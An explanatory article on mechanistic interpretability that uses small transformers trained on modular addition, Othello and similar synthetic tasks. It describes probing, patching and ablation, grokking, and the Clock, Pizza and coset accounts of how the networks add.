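# Small Transformers Trained on Board Games, Modular Arithmetic and Formal Languages as Test Beds for Interpretability

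## Why researchers train small transformers on solved problems

A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions are good. Nobody chooses the procedure that the trained weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that procedure from the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

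There is no complete set of rules for English text, so a researcher who proposes that some part of a language model does a particular job often has nothing exact to check the proposal against. Some researchers therefore study problems that people already know how to solve, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, or listing the legal moves in a board game. A program generates examples, a small transformer trains on them from random starting weights, and the researcher then examines how the trained network works. Researchers call these tasks synthetic because known rules generate the data, which means anyone can compute the correct answer to any input.

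Shrinking the network and simplifying the data are separate decisions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) kept ordinary text but studied transformers of at most two layers, with one of the two standard layer types removed, because a model like GPT-3, with 96 layers, was too complex to take on directly. A synthetic task simplifies the data as well.

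### From tokens to a prediction

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes training a transformer small enough to explain from end to end. Its task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A transformer processes its input as tokens, which in a language model are usually words or pieces of words. Here the three tokens are a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign.

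The network first embeds each token as a vector, in this case a list of 128 numbers, which it looks up in a table. It then adds a vector from a second table, chosen only by the token's position in the sequence. The entries in both tables start out random, and training adjusts them.

From here on there is one running vector at each position, which Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. The stream does no processing itself, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So the vector that comes out at the end is a plain sum:

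final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

This is convenient for anyone trying to take the network apart, because it splits the result into contributions from separate components.

At the start, the vector at the equals sign contains nothing about a or b. Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the vector at the equals sign by a learned matrix to get a "query", and the vector at each position so far by a different matrix to get a "key". Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then computes a "value" vector for each position, averages these vectors using the weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the equals sign. Elhage and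 colleagues point out that different matrices determine which positions a head copies from and what it copies, so a researcher can study the two separately.

The modular-addition network has four attention heads, which on average put between 0.1% and 0.4% of their weight on the equals sign, leaving almost all of it for the two numbers. In a language model, attention determines what a word means in context. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", where attention can add information from nearby words like "mud" and "fish" to the word's vector, indicating that it means a riverbank.

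The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, comes next and processes each position separately. In this network, it computes 512 weighted sums of the 128 numbers in the stream and replaces every negative result with zero. The 512 results are the activations of its neurons. The MLP then converts them back into 128 numbers and adds those to the stream. Without a step like replacing negatives with zero, an MLP could only produce weighted sums of its input.

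Finally a matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into logits, one raw score for each of the 113 possible answers. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. A large language model repeats the attention and MLP steps dozens of times and ends with a logit for every token in its vocabulary. (Most also rescale the vector before each layer, which Nanda and colleagues left out.)

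### Probes, interventions and ablations

Suppose a transformer has learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board, from nothing but lists of earlier moves. A researcher wants to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to the board. One way is to collect activations from many games, label each with the true contents of some square, and train a small classifier, a probe, to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum,

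score = w · x + b

where x is the activation vector and w and b are what the probe learns. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this square occupied?", a positive score means yes. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

The network may never use the information that a probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks trained on language tasks can encode linguistic properties that those tasks do not require. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with its target.

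Before training, the modular-addition network's embedding table holds 113 random vectors of 128 numbers each. These vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some weighted sum of their entries reproduces any yes-or-no labelling of the 113 numbers. Given enough examples, a linear probe at the first position could therefore correctly classify the first input, a, as prime or not prime, even for pairs (a, b) the probe was not trained on. It could do this although the network has learned nothing and its task does not depend on whether a is prime.

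As a standard precaution, researchers run a control task. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only the original probe's accuracy above that baseline. A probe trained on random labels for the 113 numbers would score as well as one trained on primality, so the primality probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents primality. But a probe can pass this check and still detect information that the model doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

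To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the network and see what happens to the output. Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy in which a crow sits outside a window where two friends play Othello and call out their moves. After a while the crow begins to call out legal moves itself, and someone finds seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the current board. Finding this match corresponds to probing. To intervene, someone chases the crow away, moves a few seeds, and listens for whether it comes back and calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. In a transformer, researchers edit the activations that seem to encode a disc's color, for example to change it from black to white, and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

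Activation patching, a common form of intervention, replaces activations in one run of a network with activations from another run of the same network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model completing "the capital of France is" while a researcher swaps in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component moves the answer from Paris toward Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two prompts. Researchers learn nothing from the swap about what the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

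Ablation is the special case where the researcher deletes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. Nanda and colleagues ablated the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP on its way to the logits. Accuracy did not change, and the loss remained tiny, rising from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the average. So for practical purposes the answer reaches the logits through the MLP, and researchers can leave the bypass out of their description of the network.

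If disabling a component ruins the network's output, that is evidence that the component was necessary. Researchers test whether it was sufficient by disabling everything else. Nanda and colleagues ran both tests on a handful of wave-like patterns they had found in the logits. Removing any one of them made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except these patterns made it slightly better.

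An ablation may have no effect because another part of the network compensated, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the deleted information was unused. An ablation that harms performance may do so because the edited activations are unlike any that occurred in training, and the network's behaviour is then weak evidence of what the component normally does.

### What a researcher knows in advance

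People often say that synthetic tasks come with "ground truth", which can mean three different things: the rules that generate the data, the hidden state behind each sequence, or the algorithm that the network runs. In Othello, for example, the hidden state after the twentieth move is the position of the discs, which isn't in the list of moves but can be worked out from it.

Any synthetic task gives the researcher the rules and the hidden state, which in modular addition is just the two numbers and their sum. It doesn't necessarily reveal the algorithm the network uses. The researcher knows that algorithm in advance if a person wrote the weights by hand or a compiler translated a program into them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a third method, interchange intervention training, which makes a network conform to an explanation chosen beforehand. When the weights come from ordinary training,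 the algorithm is what the researcher is trying to find.

Knowing what task a network performs does not tell researchers how the network performs it. In modular addition, a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, while a network might store the answers to all 12,769 possible pairs. Both procedures give the same output for every input, so testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. The trained network used a third method, based on sines and cosines, which researchers understood only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

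The same caution applies to hidden states. A network might get most legal Othello moves right through a large collection of rules of thumb, without keeping track of the position. But because the position is known, researchers have labels for training probes and an exact prediction for each intervention. If the network relies on its encoding of a certain disc, flipping that encoding should change the predicted moves to those that are legal on the altered board. The rules of Othello determine which moves those are, whereas for most English sentences nobody can list the continuations that should follow a comparable change.

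Small transformers also take little compute to train. The modular-addition network, for example, has only a little over 220,000 weights. Training data can be unlimited, as with Othello, where a program can generate as many random games as researchers need. Modular addition has a finite set of inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could train on 30% of the pairs and test on all the others, which made their test accuracy exact rather than an estimate from a sample. Because each run took little compute, they could also train with five different random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training) and repeat the experiment with other moduli and network sizes to see which findings were accidents of one run. Doing the same with a large language model would mean paying to train it several times.

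Biologists get similar benefits from fruit flies and *E. coli*, and interpretability researchers have borrowed their term "model organism". Sharkey and colleagues say an ideal one would be open source, cheap, easy to use and representative of a broad range of systems, with public training data, a repeatable training process and versions trained from several random seeds. They judge that the networks used so far, including the modular-addition transformer, meet only some of these criteria. The modular-addition transformer most obviously falls short on representativeness, because all it does is add.

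### Two reasons the results might look too tidy

The main worry about this research is that the neat mechanisms it finds may be specific to neat tasks. This worry contains two claims that people often conflate, though either could be true without the other.

Findings from networks trained on solved problems may not carry over to networks trained on ordinary language. Addition modulo 113 follows a single rule with no exceptions, and the rule treats all 113 numbers alike. That regularity may be why training produces a compact mechanism. Ordinary language is full of exceptions and ambiguity, and its phrases nest inside one another. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) notes that many synthetic datasets are flat or sequential and lack this nesting. A network trained on text might then contain no comparably compact mechanism,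 and methods that work well on modular addition would have nothing similar to find. Nanda and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own result, because a single circuit (a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step) solves their task, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder problems. Beckmann and Queloz are similarly cautious about Othello, which they call a "fruit fly" experiment because the board is a closed system with finitely many states and no hidden information.

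The other claim is that researchers may pick tasks they expect to give clean results and publish the ones that do. Sharkey and colleagues use the name "Streetlight Interpretability" for studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse, and add that attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful. Their criticism also applies to work on language models. Barez and colleagues likewise object that papers tend to report carefully selected examples and may leave out failures.

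Researchers could test whether regularity produces tidy mechanisms by training similar networks on tasks that differ in regularity and comparing what forms inside. That comparison would not reveal selection by researchers. Measuring selection would require counting all the synthetic tasks that people have tried to reverse-engineer, including the ones they gave up on.

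## The trigonometric algorithm found in modular addition

Modular addition became a standard test case because of grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples that Power, Burda and colleagues named in *Grokking* (2022). They trained two-layer transformers on only some of the possible examples from several small algorithmic tasks, and kept training long after the networks had answered all of those correctly. Accuracy on the remaining examples stayed poor for a long time and then, in many runs, rose sharply.

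The jump was puzzling because a network that already answers every training example correctly has very little error left to learn from. Nanda and colleagues studied what changed inside the network before the jump. They trained their transformer on about 3,800 sums, 30% of the total, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They applied weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each update, here by 0.1%, so that weights shrink towards zero unless they help to lower the loss. The network soon got all its training sums right, but it got few of the others right until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%.

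### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like turning the hand of a clock with 113 marks, numbered from 0 to 112. To add 50 and 80, the hand starts at 0 and turns 50 marks, then 80 more. It passes 0 on the way and stops at 17, which is 130 − 113. A full turn brings the hand back to where it was, so there is no need to subtract 113 separately.

The clock still works if each unit moves the hand by k marks, where k is any whole number from 1 to 112. Since 113 is prime, the 113 numbers still land on different marks, only in a different order. The number k is the frequency, and the angle for a number n is w·n, where

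w = 2πk / 113

A network can store a position on the clock as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network does this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call key frequencies.

At each key frequency, the embedding table supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This takes no calculation: there are only 113 possible inputs, so the table can simply contain the right values. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values in pairs and combine the products, which gives the coordinates of the sum:

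cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this position with that of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The comparison is a weighted sum, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that training can store in the weights. The result is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these results over the key frequencies.

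At frequency 14, for example, the number 50 moves the hand 14 × 50 = 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 moves it 1,120 marks, which is nine full turns and 103 marks. The leftover 22 and 103 marks add up to 125, or one full turn and 12 marks. The answer, 17, is also at mark 12, because 14 × 17 = 238, which is two full turns and 12 marks. In coordinates, 50 is at (0.341, 0.940) and 80 is at (0.849, −0.528), so the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

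One frequency would be enough if the network had perfect precision and unlimited weights. But at every frequency, some wrong answer is one mark away from the correct one on the clock and scores almost as high. At frequency 1, 18 is one mark from the correct answer, 17. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. It is eight units from 17, and eight units move the hand 112 marks, one short of a full turn. A second frequency helps because it puts the numbers in a different order. At frequency 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. The table gives the scores of four candidate answers to 50 + 80 when every frequency has equal weight.

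| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 only | Frequencies 14 and 35 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | 0.345 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 1.955 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does with all five frequencies. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so the size of the gap matters. To make 17 a thousand times as probable as its closest rival, a network with a single frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500. With five frequencies a factor of about 3 is enough, which is a great advantage when weight decay penalises large weights. (In the trained network the weights are unequal: frequencies 42 and 52 count for about one and a half times as much as the other three.)

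### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the embedding table. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies (k and 113 − k give the same waves), and a Fourier transform measures the strength of each. A table of random numbers contains all 56 at roughly equal strength. In the trained table, only six had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The attention weights and MLP neuron activations also varied periodically with a and b. This much periodicity is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

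The output weights are more informative. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank, the number of independent directions in the neurons' activations that affect the logits, could be as high as 113. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. They then measured the neurons' activations along each direction. Along the cosine direction for frequency 41, the main terms were 44.8·cos(wa)·cos(wb) and −44.8·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The coefficients are equal and opposite, as the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a+b) accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance.

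Most individual neurons fit the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula using one frequency, with terms like cos(wa) and products like cos(wa)·cos(wb), explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The attention heads do some of the multiplying. The weight a head puts on a rather than b varies as a wave, and the head multiplies that weight by a value vector that also contains waves. Two of the four heads produce products at a single frequency this way. The other two have weights that always add up to about one, so together they just strengthen the original waves.

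To check that the network depends on these quantities, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed them and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between the MLP and the logits | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
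| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network's loss was higher than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. The lower losses in the table have no practical value because accuracy was already perfect, but they suggest that the parts of the logits that the trigonometric algorithm doesn't explain were mostly noise.

The networks from the other four random seeds learned the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies that varied from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the algorithm in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. The fit varied, with a sum of cosines explaining 95% of the variance in the main network's logits but only 64% in a network that was trained on 80% of the pairs and used just two frequencies. Some networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight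 decay also generalised, but their embedding tables contained many frequencies and so were not sparse.

### What changes before accuracy does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved before it improved test accuracy. They used the ablations to build two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden jump and are causally connected to it.

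Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the trigonometric circuit improves, even if memorised answers are interfering with it. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect them. A network that gets its training sums right by trigonometry should get them wrong without the key frequencies.

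For the first 1,400 epochs or so, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. This means the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to trigonometry on the sums it already got right. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the memorised answers disappeared. The sudden drop in test loss that gave grokking its name came only then, after the network had built most of the circuit responsible for it.

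Nanda and colleagues conjecture that memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the trigonometric circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, so weight decay favours the circuit once there are enough examples. Several of their experiments fit this explanation. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the network never grokked. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised straight away, but with 10% or 20% it still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorise, networks generalised only when they trained them with five times the original weight decay.

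Both progress measures depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. They mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, but this still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies why each neuron ends up with a single frequency, using a simpler network with no attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Each frequency has one phase (how far its wave is shifted) in the neuron's input weights and another in its output weights. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out strong and its output phase is close to twice its input phase. The stronger a frequency becomes,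 the faster it grows, so a small initial lead is enough for it to dominate the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified version with very small starting weights and squaring in place of the usual activation function.

They also observed grokking in this network when they trained it on 75% of the pairs. They say the memorising network already contains a rough version of the waves, and weight decay later removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account of the cleanup, but the two accounts differ on the timing of other changes. In the transformer, the total size of the weights was already falling during circuit formation, while in He and colleagues' network it kept growing through the first stage of generalisation. The two experiments used different architectures, moduli and amounts of data, so it's unclear which difference is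 responsible.

### How the MLP multiplies

The evidence so far identifies the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. That step needs explaining because the algorithm requires products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), and the MLP's only operation besides weighted sums is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons but didn't derive those formulas from the weights.

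Part of the answer is that squaring a sum produces a product: (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². ReLU partly resembles squaring, because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x. He and colleagues found that in their trained networks the phases of the neurons at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so the contributions from the x half cancel out. They then replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every sum right with |x| or x², but with x or x³, which change sign when x does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing among 23 answers.

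The squares x² and y² in the formula also raise the scores of 2a and 2b. He and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of their network, with squaring and perfectly balanced neurons, each of these gets half as much extra score as the correct answer, a+b. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the correct answer is 17 and the runners-up would be 100 and 47. The network still gives the correct answer as long as its weights are large enough for softmax to separate 17 from the runners-up.

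Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the calculation for ReLU itself. They used transformers that add modulo 59 and fixed the attention so that a and b always get a weight of one half each. Such networks use a variant known as the Pizza algorithm. The MLP receives the average of two points on a circle, which lies at an angle of w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite. To get the coordinates of the sum, the MLP has to double that angle.

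Each neuron at a given frequency has its own phase, φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b and is the same for all neurons at that frequency, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)), and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Suppose you plot the product of these two quantities against φ. Each neuron then corresponds to a rectangle, with a height given by the curve at the neuron's phase and a width given by the size of its weights. Since the phases are spread around the whole circle, the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve, and calculus gives that area exactly:

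∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the comparison between a+b and c that the algorithm needs. So the neurons jointly carry out numerical integration, the method of estimating an area by adding up rectangles, although no single neuron computes a clean product.

Yip and colleagues compared the rectangles with the exact integral for every input to one network and found average errors of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. But running a network on every input requires no understanding of it, so they also tried to prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. The proven limits were between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% carries some information, and a wrong description of the MLP would be unlikely to yield such a proof. Still, the limits are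 more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of an efficient way to account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

The account also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 training runs with different random seeds, 100 produced networks in which each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies. Holding the attention fixed removed one of the two places where Nanda and colleagues' transformer multiplies, so the result doesn't directly apply to that network.

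*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) prove that the phases need no careful arrangement: idealised ReLU networks that use waves with random input phases almost certainly add correctly if they have enough neurons. The proofs apply to constructed networks in the limit of unlimited width. They make it less surprising that ordinary training finds such a solution, but they are not evidence that a particular trained network uses it.

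### The same algorithm in other networks

Waves may be the best solution available to a broad class of networks, which would explain why training repeatedly produces them. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) considered simplified networks with one hidden layer that add several numbers. They asked which weights of a given total size produce the largest margin, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. They proved that, if the network is wide enough, each neuron in the best solution uses a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. The small networks studied by He and colleagues do use all 11 frequencies. The theorem accounts for the transformer's use of waves, but it doesn't explain why the transformer used only five of 56 frequencies.

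Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found a similarly short list of frequencies in a recurrent network without attention. Such a network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single internal state, so it has to combine a and b differently from a transformer. The network was trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and relied on six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Its unembedding needed 12 directions, two per frequency, just as the transformer's needed ten for five. The final state contained the cosine and sine of w(a+b) with errors of at most about 2%.

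This network had more frequencies than it needed for high accuracy. Removing any one of the six left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% with two gone, then fell to 87.3% with three gone, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and 0.885%, the level of chance, with all six. Nanda and colleagues reported that removing any key frequency from their transformer considerably increased the loss. The two results are compatible because loss can rise a great deal while the correct answer still has the highest logit.

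All these networks only add, but in *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) made addition one part of a longer task. Their sequences first assign numbers to variables and then ask for a sum modulo 59, as in "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where the answer is 36. Some sums contain two plain numbers, others one or two variables. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was withheld, the network never saw c + 3 with c = 1 either. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum during training. The trained transformer, which had two attention layers and one MLP, got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in an unfamiliar position.

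The first attention layer copies each variable's name to the assigned number that follows it, and copies the two terms of the sum to the final equals sign. The second layer then copies the numbers with matching variable names to the equals sign. The MLP therefore receives nearly the same vector for "b + 4" with b = 3 as for "3 + 4". Exoo and colleagues tested this by removing the rest of the network and feeding the second layer's versions of two numbers directly into the MLP. The output was correct for 99.94% of all pairs.

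The parts formed in sequence. The MLP learned to add during roughly the first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply as the attention layers began to fetch the right numbers. For roughly another 10,000 steps, the network still couldn't retrieve the value of b when b was the second item in the sum, an arrangement that never occurred in training. It learned to do this between steps 14,500 and 16,000.

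*Assign and Add* is evidence that the addition circuit can remain intact as a reusable part of a larger mechanism. The test is fairly easy, because Exoo and colleagues combined two operations that researchers had already studied separately, and left out a first-layer MLP that the task did not need. Their detailed analysis covers a single training run. A second run had similar jumps in accuracy at different times, and its late fault affected a different variable. The evidence for a match with the trigonometric algorithm is also less thorough than in Nanda and colleagues' work. The published comparison shows one neuron, whose input closely follows the predicted wave at frequency 11.

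## Other algorithms for addition, multiplication and permutations

Universality is the idea that networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm, which would let researchers take one apart and know how the rest work. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way, from weak universality, in which the networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The modular-addition transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained from five random seeds fit the weak version, because they all used waves but their key frequencies varied.

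Those five networks had the same architecture. A different architecture might lead to a different algorithm.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two types of one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One type had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that a and b always got equal weight. Both types learned to add perfectly.

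The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies coordinates to find the point at angle w(a+b), and at each frequency it gives a candidate answer c the score

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Attention can multiply only if its weights depend on the input, so a network with fixed attention instead averages the points on the circle that represent the two numbers, which gives their midpoint. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions closest to each line look like pizza slices.

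The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7. Their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The score reflects this:

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only about 0.03 for the pairs that come closest. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on the others.

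Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two diagnostics. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. The responses are identical if the network just averages the two embeddings, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a−b, as a fraction of its overall variation. It should be low for Pizza, whose score depends on a−b, and high for Clock. The table compares one network of each type. Its last row gives the accuracy with only the three strongest circles left in the embeddings.

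| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With just one circle kept in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

To see what happens between the two types, Zhong and colleagues mixed the attention patterns:

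attention used = α · learned attention + (1 − α) · constant attention

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results from many networks trained with α between 0 and 1. Networks with low α learned Pizza and those with high α learned Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks. The paper attributes this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight is still a single number per position. Some networks near the boundary may use Pizza at some frequencies and Clock at others.

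These statistics leave out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues counted the embeddings as circular in only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy, and in between 6% and 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves. The filter required the four main components of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component could fail it and still add by trigonometry. The results don't show how many of the excluded networks did so.

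### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza carry out the same general procedure in different ways, as two programs with different code can. The proposed procedure is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the number that the sets share.

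This doesn't work modulo a prime, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the clock for some frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, adding 8 moves the hand almost back to where it started, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset around 17. A neuron tuned to that frequency responds similarly to all of them. Neurons at other frequencies respond to different sets, and the correct answer is the one number that belongs to all of them.

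McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers, on prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a single wave in a plus a single wave in b. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings when they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, using more complicated combinations in the later layers of transformers. Modulo 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, the ones that give exact cosets.

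The proposal also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that a network can separate the correct answer from the rest with a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of keeping every wrong answer's score below 3.6, compared with 4 for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

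Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding table or another layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why.

It is debatable how much the proposal unifies. Every wave is positive for half of its cycle, so any neuron that computes a wave will respond to an approximate coset. The preference modulo 66 and the logarithmic growth are better evidence because neither was guaranteed. Neither shows whether Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing at the level of detail that Zhong and colleagues studied.

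### The shape of the circuits

Several of the same researchers studied that level directly in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and plotted their combined inputs for all 3,481 pairs modulo 59. All pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle if attention had already added the angles, as the Clock algorithm requires, whereas the points would fill a disc if attention had only averaged the embeddings.

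They got a disc for both types of network, including two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in each case. In both, the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a dependence on a−b that was supposed to be unique to Pizza.

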